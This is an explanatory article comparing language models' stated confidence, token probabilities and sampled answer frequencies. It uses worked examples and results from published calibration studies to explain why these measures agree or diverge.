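# Do a language model's stated, token-level and sampled probabilities agree?

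## Three ways to read a probability from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by continuing the text it is given. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they answer some factual questions wrongly. A probability for each answer would let a person or another program set the doubtful ones aside for checking. There are three common ways to get one. The model can write a number itself ("I am 90% sure"). A researcher can look up the probability the model assigned to the words of the answer. Or the researcher can ask the same question many times and count how often the answer comes back.

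The three probabilities can differ widely for a single answer. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five small models and found almost no correlation between the models' stated confidence and how consistently they answered. They note that studies often treat measures of this kind as interchangeable.

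### From text to probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far (the context), the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any size, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

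$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities then each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This list of probabilities for the next token is the model's output distribution.

To write text, the software draws one token at random from the distribution, weighted by probability, adds it to the context and runs the network again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of a model that receives "Who directed Fight Club?", draws "David", and on the next pass draws "Fincher". Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature makes the tokens' chances of being drawn more or less even. The software can also take the most probable token every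 time, which is called greedy decoding.

A language model's probabilities come from training, in which developers repeatedly adjust the network to give more probability to the token that came next in a very large body of text. A model with only this training is a base model. Its output distribution estimates how a text will continue rather than what is true, so a popular misconception can get a high probability.

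Assistants go through a second stage, post-training, in which developers train the base model further on instructions, human preferences or rewards. In one widespread form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's preferences among replies determine the reward. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Just Ask for Calibration* that RLHF encourages a model to put its probability on the most preferred answers, whereas base-model training encourages it to match the relative frequency of the possible answers. So there is reason to suspect, before looking at any data, that a probability of 0.9 means something different in an assistant than in its base model.

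### One question, three numbers

Suppose someone asks a model how many days there are from 3 March to 19 July, and tells it to work out the sum first, then answer, then say how sure it is. The model adds up the months, answers "138", which is correct, and then writes "90%". That 90% is its stated probability, which much of the literature calls "verbalized confidence".

A researcher now looks at the output distribution at the point in the reply where the model was about to write its answer. The token "138" has a probability of 0.98 there, and this is the token probability. The model had already written "119 + 19 =", so only a simple addition remained.

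Next, the researcher asks the question 100 times, and the model works out the answer from scratch each time. It answers 138 in 64 replies and 137 in 8. In the other 28, it answers 139 because it counted both end dates. The answer frequency of "138" is 0.64.

These figures are made up, but a real model could produce them without malfunctioning. The 0.98 applies only to the last step of one particular piece of working. The 0.64 covers the whole process from question to answer, including every point where the working can go wrong. The model generated the 90% as text, token by token like the rest of the reply, and nothing in the procedure ties it to either of the other numbers.

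Each of these three channels also involves choices that the example leaves out. A stated probability depends on how one asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and, separately, for one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two sets of replies was only 0.126, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

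Token probabilities are harder to interpret when an answer has more than one token, because multiplying them penalizes longer answers. Keeling and Street calculate that fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, therefore take the geometric mean, which is 0.8 in that example. A token probability also depends on the context. When Kim and Kang measured it for the same answers in two contexts, it averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

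An answer's probability is also split among its possible wordings. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a quiz question but different strings of tokens, each with its own probability. Counting samples avoids this problem if the researcher first groups replies by meaning. Tian and colleagues did so by having another language model judge whether two answers were equivalent. Counting still misleads when a question has many right answers. A model asked for a composite number below 100 may reliably give a correct answer but rarely give the same number twice, so the low frequency of each answer would not reflect doubt.

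### Two hybrids

Some measures sit between the channels, and two of them come up often enough to need names.

P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers first sample an answer from the model. Then they write a new prompt that contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and they read the probability that the model gives to option A. This is a token probability, but it is closer in subject to a stated confidence because it concerns whether an answer is right, not which words come next. Since the model judges the answer by choosing between two fixed options, different phrasings of the answer no longer split the probability between them. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated,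 but it improved when the researchers added examples.

The expected stated probability starts from the moment when a model is about to write its confidence. The lottery will pick one number, but the output distribution holds a probability for each number it might have picked. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, a method for training models to state better confidences, take the logits of the tokens 0 to 100 and apply softmax to those alone, which gives a weight *q* for every percentage. The expected stated probability is the weighted average

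$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \cdot \frac{i}{100}$$

*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) gives an example in which the weights are 0.803 on 95, 0.179 on 90, and small remainders on 98, 85 and 80. The weighted average is 94, while greedy decoding would have written 95. The difference can be much larger. If a model put half its weight on 95 and half on 50, its expected stated probability would be 72.5%, although it would only ever write 95 or 50.

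This hybrid resembles the stated channel because it equals the average that the stated numbers would approach if one sampled very many of them without changing the token probabilities. Researchers who cannot see those probabilities sometimes average a handful of replies instead, as Freedman and Toni also do with five. The details of the formula vary. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model writes a single digit after "0." and each digit counts as the middle of its range, so a 9 means 0.95. The result therefore always lies between 0.05 and 0.95, whatever the token probabilities are.

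### Agreement, calibration and coherence

A complaint that a model's probabilities are "inconsistent" or "unreliable" can mean several things, and it is worth keeping them apart.

Two channels agree on a claim if they give it the same probability. In a looser sense, they agree if they rank a set of claims in the same order. In the invented example above, they do not agree.

A channel is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. For example, 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% should be true. Calibration is a property of a collection of claims, so we can't tell from the single answer "138" whether 90% was well calibrated.

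Coherence concerns the probabilities that one channel gives to several related claims. Freedman and Toni test two rules of probability. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1, and a specific claim cannot be more probable than the general claim that contains it. A model that states 90% for "the answer is 138" and, in a separate conversation, 30% for "the answer is not 138" breaks the first rule. Testing coherence or agreement doesn't require the correct answers, so researchers can test both on forecasts whose outcomes nobody knows yet. They can measure calibration only once the outcomes are known. A perfectly coherent channel can still be badly wrong, for instance if it gives 0.9 to each of several false claims and 0.1 to each of their negations.

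Two channels can both be calibrated and still give different probabilities for the same question, because calibration doesn't require them both to track the true chance that each answer is right. An example with four questions shows this. Suppose that a model answers two of them correctly.

| Question | Model's answer | Channel X | Channel Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
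| 2 | right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Two perfectly calibrated channels can still disagree. Suppose channel X gives 0.5 to each of four answers, two of which are right, while channel Y gives 1 to the two right answers and 0 to the two wrong ones. The channels differ by 0.5 on every question, and only Y helps decide which answers to check. If both channels instead gave 0.9 to every answer, they would agree completely, but both would be overconfident by 0.4.

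### Measures

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6. Four of the first five are right, and two of the second five are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. Lower is better. The ECE depends somewhat on how it is calculated. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions into each bin, and Tian and colleagues describe the gap as squared, so small differences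 between ECE values from separate papers mean little.

ECE has a larger weakness, which is that it doesn't measure whether a channel separates right answers from wrong ones. In the table, channels X and Y both have a perfect ECE of 0. Tian and colleagues make the same point about a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50%. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten answers above contain six right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Random confidences would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the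 order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged, while the ECE would rise from 0.15 to 0.225. In the table, X has an AUROC of 0.5 and Y has an AUROC of 1.

Something close to channel X occurs in real data. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with the degree of agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068) but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064). Resolution measures how far a score sorts answers into groups of differing accuracy. The models were right 28% of the time, and most of the stated scores, after calibration, clustered near that base rate. The sampled answers had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and so reflects both calibration and resolution. The models had at most 7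 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to larger models.

Total variation distance compares two distributions directly, so unlike ECE and AUROC, it can be calculated without knowing which answers were right. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each possible answer. In the sampled replies to the date question, the answers 138, 139 and 137 had shares of 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08. Suppose the model is asked to state a probability for each of the three and writes 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The differences are 0.26, 0.21 and 0.05, which sum to 0.52, so the distance is 0.26. This is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

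### What commercial models let an outsider see

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its whole output distribution. With a commercial model that runs on a company's servers, the company decides what to return, and it often leaves out probabilities. Tian and colleagues had this problem in 2023 with the best-known assistants of the time, so they estimated even the token-level quantities, including P(True), by counting ten samples. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) uses sampling and stated confidence for the same reason.

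The restriction persists in newer models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not support log probabilities, which is how such services normally report token probabilities. It also doesn't let users set the temperature, so outsiders can count answers only under OpenAI's own settings. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that the earlier models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both provided log probabilities when their reasoning was switched off.

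Stated probabilities are popular largely because they require so little. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists what each method requires. Token probabilities take one call to the model, but the provider has to reveal them. Sampling needs only text, but it takes one call per sample. A stated probability needs only text and a single call, and it works on any model that will follow the instruction. But the direct comparisons between these methods rely on open models, mostly small ones. Kim and Kang's main experiments use five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with a check on four larger ones of up to 72 billion.

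## When token probabilities and answer frequencies match

Token probability and answer frequency are more closely connected to each other than either is to a stated probability, because the software samples answers from the same distribution that the token probabilities describe. Under some conditions the two mathematically have to be equal, so finding that they match reveals nothing about the model. If a study finds a large gap under those conditions, it has usually measured two different quantities.

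### One token, drawn as the model weights it

Suppose a model has to answer a question with "Yes" or "No", and its output distribution gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and "No" 0.30. If each answer is sampled independently from the same context, the share of "Yes" answers approaches 0.70 as the number of samples grows. Keeling and Street state the general result that, with random sampling, the frequencies of one-token answers converge on the token probabilities. Post-training may make the distribution much more lopsided, but the answers are then sampled from the new distribution, so their frequencies still converge on its probabilities.

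With a limited number of samples the match is only approximate. The standard error of a frequency, which is the typical size of its chance deviation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

for 100 samples. About 95 times in 100, the count of "Yes" will lie between 61 and 79. With ten samples the standard error is 0.145, so five or nine "Yes" answers out of ten would be unremarkable. Ten is a common budget all the same. Tian and colleagues drew ten, and so did Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, a study of models that take images as well as text. An answer with a probability of 0.9 comes back ten times out of ten in about 35% of such trials, so a frequency of 1.0 is weak evidence that the probability is above 0.9. Cutting the standard error to 0.01 in the "Yes" example would take 2,100 samples.

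The result also holds for longer answers if the researcher counts exact strings. If "David" has a probability of 0.8 and "Fincher" has a probability of 0.95 after "David", the model will write "David Fincher" in 76% of replies. Token probabilities and answer frequencies can differ when the samples come from an altered distribution, when the researcher counts something other than exact strings, or when the model writes other text before it answers.

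### Temperature and truncation

Temperature divides every logit by a number *T* before softmax. In terms of the original probabilities, this raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 0.5 the exponent is 2. The squares of 0.70 and 0.30 are 0.49 and 0.09, so the larger probability rises from 70% to 84.5%. At *T* = 2 the exponent is one half. The square roots are about 0.84 and 0.55, so the larger probability falls from 70% to about 60%.

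| Temperature | Share of "Yes" | Share of "No" |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 (greedy decoding) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sampling answers at temperature 0.5 and reading token probabilities at temperature 1 produces a gap of 0.145 between the frequencies and the probabilities. The gap comes only from the difference in temperature, so using the same temperature for both removes it. Keeling and Street treat the user's choice of temperature as an objection to inferring credences from samples. They regard the temperature used in training, typically 1, as the most obvious candidate for a non-arbitrary value.

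Temperature can't change which answer is most common when answers are a single token, but it can when they are longer, because it acts on each token separately. Suppose a model is asked who wrote a novel, and its first token is "George" with probability 0.6 or "Dickens" with probability 0.4. After "George", "Eliot" and "Orwell" each have probability 0.5. At temperature 1, "Dickens" is the most frequent answer at 40%, against 30% each for "George Eliot" and "George Orwell". At temperature 0.5, the probability of "George" rises to 0.692, so each of the two "George" answers gets 34.6%, while "Dickens" drops to 30.8%. Greedy decoding always picks "George" first, so it never produces "Dickens", even though "Dickens" is the most probable complete answer at temperature 1.

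Truncation has a similar effect. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold *p*. Both methods discard the other tokens and scale up the probabilities of those they keep so that they sum to 1. If four possible answers have probabilities 0.70, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.03, a top-p threshold of 0.9 keeps the first two, which then appear in about 76% and 24% of the samples. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the first, which then appears in every sample. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because a discarded answer can never appear.

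Sampling at a temperature of 1 with the top-p threshold set to 1, which keeps every token, gives undistorted samples. Studies don't always use these settings. Welch and colleagues, for example, ran each model with its recommended decoding parameters. That is sensible for measuring how consistent a model is in ordinary use, but the resulting frequencies need not converge on the token probabilities at temperature 1.

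### One answer in many wordings

The two readings also part when an answer's probability is split among several wordings. Imagine that a model asked for the first US president writes "Washington" with probability 0.35, "George Washington" with 0.25, "It was George Washington" with 0.15 and "John Adams" with 0.25. The most probable string has only 0.35, yet the model names Washington 75% of the time. The probability to compare with an answer frequency is therefore the sum over all strings that mean the same thing:

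$$P(\text{meaning} \mid q) = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{meaning}} P(s \mid q)$$

Nobody can list every possible wording of an answer, so researchers group sampled replies by meaning, which they call semantic clustering. The share of samples in a group estimates the total probability of all wordings with that meaning. Adding up the token-level probabilities of the distinct strings in the group also gives an estimate, but it is normally too low, because it leaves out any wording that wasn't sampled.

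Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar built a measure of uncertainty on such groups in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect made-up answers. As Welch and colleagues describe the original method, it samples several replies, groups them with a separate model for natural language inference (one that judges whether one text follows from another), and computes the entropy over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_c P(c \mid q) \log P(c \mid q)$$

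Here *c* runs over the meanings. Entropy is 0 when all the probability lies on one meaning, and it grows as the probability spreads out. In the example, using natural logarithms, entropy is 0.56 over the two meanings and 1.35 over the four strings. The difference comes entirely from variation in phrasing, which doesn't indicate whether the model is unsure who the first president was.

Semantic entropy measures the spread of a whole distribution, so it is not the probability of any one answer. A model that gave Adams 0.75 and Washington 0.25 would have the same entropy as one that gave Adams 0.25 and Washington 0.75. The grouping also relies on a second model, whose mistakes affect the measurement. Welch and colleagues left the measure out of their comparison partly for this reason.

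Length normalization deals with a different problem, the tendency of long answers to get tiny probabilities. Versions of it include the geometric mean that Kim and Kang used and perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean. These scores can be useful for ranking answers, but they are not probabilities. Suppose a model has four possible answers of two tokens each, and every token has a probability of 0.5. Each answer then has a probability of 0.25, and the four probabilities add up to 1. But each answer has a geometric mean of 0.5, and the four means add up to 2. Answer frequencies can't add up to more than 1, so a gap between a length-normalized score and a frequency doesn't show that the model is inconsistent.

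### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning, often called a trace, before they answer. The probability of an answer then depends on which traces the model might write and on what it would answer after each:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid r, q)$$

In this formula, *q* is the question, *a* the answer and *r* a complete trace. Repeated sampling estimates the left-hand side because each sample starts with a new trace. A token probability read at the end of one reply is *P(a | r, q)* on the right-hand side, for the one trace the model wrote.

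Consider a model with only two possible traces for some question. It writes the first with probability 0.7 and then answers A with probability 0.99. It writes the second with probability 0.3 and then answers B with probability 0.99. Assume that the remaining 0.01 goes to the other answer in each case. The frequency of A approaches

$$0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.696$$

or about 0.70. But a researcher who looks at one reply will almost always see a token probability of 0.99 for the answer in it, whether that answer is A or B. As with the date question, both readings are correct: the 0.99 takes the trace as given, and the 0.70 does not.

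The token probability and the answer frequency match again if the researcher averages the probability of A over every sampled trace, including the traces that end in B. This average approaches 0.696. If she instead averages the probability of whichever answer each reply gave, she gets about 0.99 again. Welch and colleagues point out that a standard entropy estimate, which averages the log probabilities of sampled replies, has the same weakness and can come out low even when the replies contradict each other. Averaging the probability of A also needs almost as many traces as counting the answers to reach the same precision. After 100 traces, its standard error is 0.045, compared with 0.046 for counting.

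In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) apply the sum to unfinished traces. They stop a trace at various points, sample many continuations from each point, and count the final answers. Sampling before any reasoning gives the ordinary answer frequency, and sampling at the end of the trace gives the same distribution over answers as the token probabilities there. In the two-trace example, the probability of A starts at 0.696 and ends at either 0.99 or 0.01. The average of those end values, weighted by how often each trace occurs, equals the starting value.

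They traced such curves for sixteen open-weight models on four benchmarks. The point at which a trace settled, which they defined as the point after which one answer keeps at least 80% of the probability, varied a great deal. Even within a single model and benchmark, its standard deviation was about a third of the trace's length. In one of their illustrations, the answer 12 leads at first, then loses its probability to 18. Token probabilities read at the end of that trace would not show that 12 had once led.

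A single greedy trace can also mislead by going wrong near its end. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, a 2025 study of reasoning traces, models continued from intermediate points of a greedy solution to competition mathematics problems. Sometimes most continuations reached the correct answer when the original solution did not, so their most common answer was more accurate than the original one.

Measurements on real models fit the two-trace picture fairly well. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on the MMLU benchmark, which has more than 15,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. The models answered immediately in one condition and reasoned step by step first in the other. With reasoning, the average probability of the chosen option rose in all seven models, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Reasoning also improved accuracy, which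 could explain part of the rise, so they looked separately at the questions on which a model chose the same option both ways and accuracy therefore couldn't differ. On those questions, the expected calibration error rose in every model, from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o. Over all questions, however, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were slightly better calibrated with reasoning. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

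Welch and colleagues tested whether an answer's probability rises because the reasoning trace mentions it. In about 3,900 replies to questions about images, they replaced every mention of the final answer in the reasoning with a placeholder and measured that answer's probability again. They evaluated the probabilities with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if sorting answers by confidence separates right from wrong as well as possible and 0 if it does no better than chance. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that repeating the answer causes much of the inflation, at least on that benchmark, though there may be other causes. Fu and colleagues describe a reply in which the reasoning didn't support the chosen option, but the option's probability was still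 about ten percentage points higher than without reasoning.

Welch and colleagues also compared an ordinary version of the model Qwen3-VL-8B with a version trained to reason. On visual mathematics problems, the rejection ratio of the answer's token probability fell from 0.432 to 0.011, making it nearly useless for finding errors, while the ratio for agreement among ten samples rose from 0.345 to 0.767. But on identifying cat and dog breeds, where reasoning brings little benefit, the ratio for agreement fell from 0.525 to 0.223. A model can reach the same wrong breed through different reasoning in all ten samples, and then the answer's frequency is high for the same reason that its token probability is.

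### The first token and the written answer

Multiple-choice tests seem to avoid most of these problems because the answer is a single letter. Many benchmarks score a model by the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply, without having it write the reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) checked whether the most probable letter matched the one the model chose in its written answer.

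They tested six post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and on 414 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The instructions ranged from "select ONE of the listed options" to an explicit instruction to start with a single letter. The models replied using greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. A classifier then identified the option chosen in each reply. It had 99% accuracy on labelled replies to the opinion questions.

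On the opinion questions, the mismatch rate for Llama 2 fell from 66.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. On MMLU, it ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2. Refusals explained much, but not all, of the mismatch on opinions. The first-token method was also sensitive to the prompt. When the prompt contained a sample question with "Answer: C", the method picked C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2, compared with 32.1% with the strictest instruction, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

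*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested whether written answers or first-token answers hold up better when questions are changed slightly with typos, swapped words or reordered options. In models with high mismatch rates, the written answers were clearly more robust. Gemma 7B, with a mismatch rate of 56.8%, also scored 50.8% on MMLU by its written answers and only 30.2% by its first tokens. For Mistral 7B, with a rate of 10.2%, the two methods were about equally robust. Formatting caused part of the problem, since Gemma usually begins with the word "Answer:" and Llama 2 with a space. Reading a later token instead helped slightly but didn't close the gap.

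None of this conflicts with the convergence result, because the usual method compares only the option letters and ignores everything else the model might write first. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Sure" with probability 0.95, C with 0.03, A with 0.01, and B and D with 0.005 each. Among the letters alone, C has 0.03 out of 0.05, or 60%. If the model nearly always goes on from "Sure" to choose A, A will be its answer in most samples. The 60% is the probability of C given that the reply opens with an option letter, which happens once in twenty replies.

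Such cases are realistic. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the most probable first token on MMLU was an option letter: 85.9% of the time for Qwen 2 7B, but only 10.7% for Phi-4 and 9.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. They also warn that a letter in first position may not be a choice, as in "A possible answer could be C". *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports first-token confidence with and without this rescaling to the letters, and notes that neither version measures the probability of the final answer line when a model reasons first. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) uses both readings, which point in different directions in four of its six comparisons about location but agree in all six about content.

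For models trained to reason, the mismatch rate is harder to interpret and sometimes impossible to measure. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, could use the letters' probabilities for GPT-4o but not for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, whose log probabilities were unavailable. In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, the first token is usually an opener such as "First" or "Let". In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin with openers of different probability rank and let it finish normally. Its answers were correct 87.7% of the time with the top-ranked opener, which had an average probability of 0.653, and 85.4% of the time with the twentieth, which had a probability of about 0.000013.

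The distribution at that position is mostly over ways to start a paragraph. A researcher who wants the model's probability for an answer has to look where the answer appears, and by then the trace has usually determined the answer.

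## Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

A model's stated confidence is not mathematically tied to the token probability of its answer, so only experiments can show whether the two agree. Researchers have compared them since at least 2022 and have disagreed about which better predicts whether an answer is right, partly because they measured token probabilities in different contexts.

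### Early comparisons

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, to state a confidence because it was poorly calibrated to begin with. Each training example was an addition or subtraction problem with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label, which was the share of problems of that type that GPT-3 answered correctly. If it solved 59% of the problems of some type, every answer of that type got the label 59%, including answers to the easy problems.

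They then compared three probabilities for each answer: the stated one, the normalized token probability of the answer, and the probability of the token "True" placed after the answer. The last closely resembles P(True), and they trained GPT-3 separately to produce it, using answers labeled true or false. They tested on two kinds of problem left out of the training: multiplication and division, and questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208?". The table gives the Brier score and the calibration error, which is an ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of answers. Lower is better for both.

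| | Many right answers: Brier | Many right answers: calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier | Multiplication and division: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Token probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Same number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

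The stated probability clearly did better on questions with many right answers. The token probability of any one answer to these questions has to be low because the model spreads its probability over many correct primes. On multiplication and division, which have only one right answer, both token measures did better than the stated probability, which was no better than always giving a single number chosen on the training set.

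The comparison also favoured the stated probability, which had been trained, over the answer's token probability, which had not. How much better the stated probability did depended on the training set. When Lin and colleagues trained the model on multiplication and division instead, the stated probability's Brier score on questions with many right answers was 0.363, only slightly better than the 0.374 for the answer's token probability.

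"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" also examines whether GPT-3 had simply learned to write out its token probabilities. Across types of multiplication and division problem, the errors of its stated confidence and its token probabilities were only moderately correlated, which the paper treats as evidence against copying. This evidence is fairly weak because it compares average errors on groups of problems, not the probabilities of individual answers.

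To test agreement directly, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, gave six models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and calculated an "internal confidence" from the token probabilities. For each option, they took the largest probability among the tokens that could stand for it, such as "B" and "b". They then divided the highest of these values by the sum of all of them. Suppose "B" has a probability of 0.56, "b" has 0.04, "A" has 0.14, the remaining options have 0.10 between them, and the other 0.16 is on tokens that name no option. The internal confidence in B is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14 + 0.10), or 0.70.

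To measure stated confidence, they gave the model a new prompt that began "A language model was asked" and included the question, the options and the chosen answer. They used the third person to keep the model from favouring its own answer. The model then picked one of six labels, from "very certain", scored as 1, to "very uncertain", scored as 0.

The rank correlation between the two measures was highest for GPT-4, at 0.35 to 0.47 depending on the dataset. It was between -0.04 and 0.01 for the original GPT-3, and between -0.14 and 0.15 for two small open models. (The paper marks all these values as statistically significant, including a 0.00, which can't be right.) Even for GPT-4, the two measures can differ widely on single questions. Asked where one would be concerned about finding a cavity, it chose "teeth" with an internal confidence of 0.69 and called the answer very certain. Asked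 where "you" met your best friend since kindergarten, it chose "school" with an internal confidence of 0.99 but gave a label equivalent to only 0.20. The second mismatch is arguably reasonable, because "school" is plainly the best option on the list but the question asks about a childhood that a language model didn't have.

A third study, *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024), used questions without answer options. The researchers prompted the model to answer in one or a few words and then add "certain" or "uncertain". The token score was the average log probability of the answer's tokens after the same prompt. To compare this continuous score with the model's statement, they chose a cut-off using a fifth of the data and counted answers on the confident side as certain. They then measured how often each signal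 matched the answer's correctness, meaning certain for a right answer or uncertain for a wrong one.

On questions that people had typed into Google, the token score correctly showed whether an answer was right in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 45% to 63% for the stated label, and it was ahead in all four models. The paper concludes that token probabilities are generally more accurate but need such a cut-off. The cut-off may account for much of the lead. Llama 2 7B answered only 30% of the questions correctly, so a rule that labels every answer "uncertain" would be right 70% of the time, compared with 73% for the token score. Across the four models, the token score beat that rule by 2 to 10 percentage points. The stated labels did worse than the rule in every model because the models labelled their answers "certain" far too often.

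The correlations between the two signals were low and varied with the dataset, ranging from 0.13 to 0.38 on single questions. Both extremes came from one version of GPT-3.5, which scored 0.13 on questions asking who a celebrity's parents are and 0.38 on questions that name the parent and ask for the child. The correlations are low partly because a two-valued label can't correlate perfectly with a continuous score. If a model says "uncertain" 19% of the time, the highest possible rank correlation is about 0.68, with the usual correction for ties, but the measured values are well below that.

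Ni and colleagues also sorted the answers by token score, divided them into ten equal groups, and correlated the group averages. On the Google questions, this raised the correlation for the same GPT-3.5 model from 0.23 to 0.90. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions, so the 0.90 means that groups of answers with lower token scores tend to contain more "uncertain" labels, not that one signal can replace the other on a given question. On the questions about celebrities' parents, even the grouped correlation was only 0.12.

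### The same answer in three contexts

These studies differed in several ways at once, including their models, questions, scales for stated confidence and ways of reading token probabilities, whereas Kim and Kang changed one thing at a time. They asked five open models questions from four datasets, giving 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 questions each. When prompted, the model wrote its best guess after the label "Guess:" and the probability that the guess was correct after "Probability:". They then kept the answer, the stated probability and the judgment of whether the answer was correct the same throughout.

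They then measured the token probability of the same answer after three different texts. With an open model, one can feed in the answer's tokens and record the probability of each, whether or not the model would have written them there. In the bare context, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply starts with the answer. In the "Answer:" context, the message is the question alone and the reply starts with "Answer:". In the "Guess:" context, where the model originally produced the answer, the message is the original prompt and the reply starts with "Guess:".

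| Score | Average score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, bare context | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, "Answer:" context | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token, "Guess:" context | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

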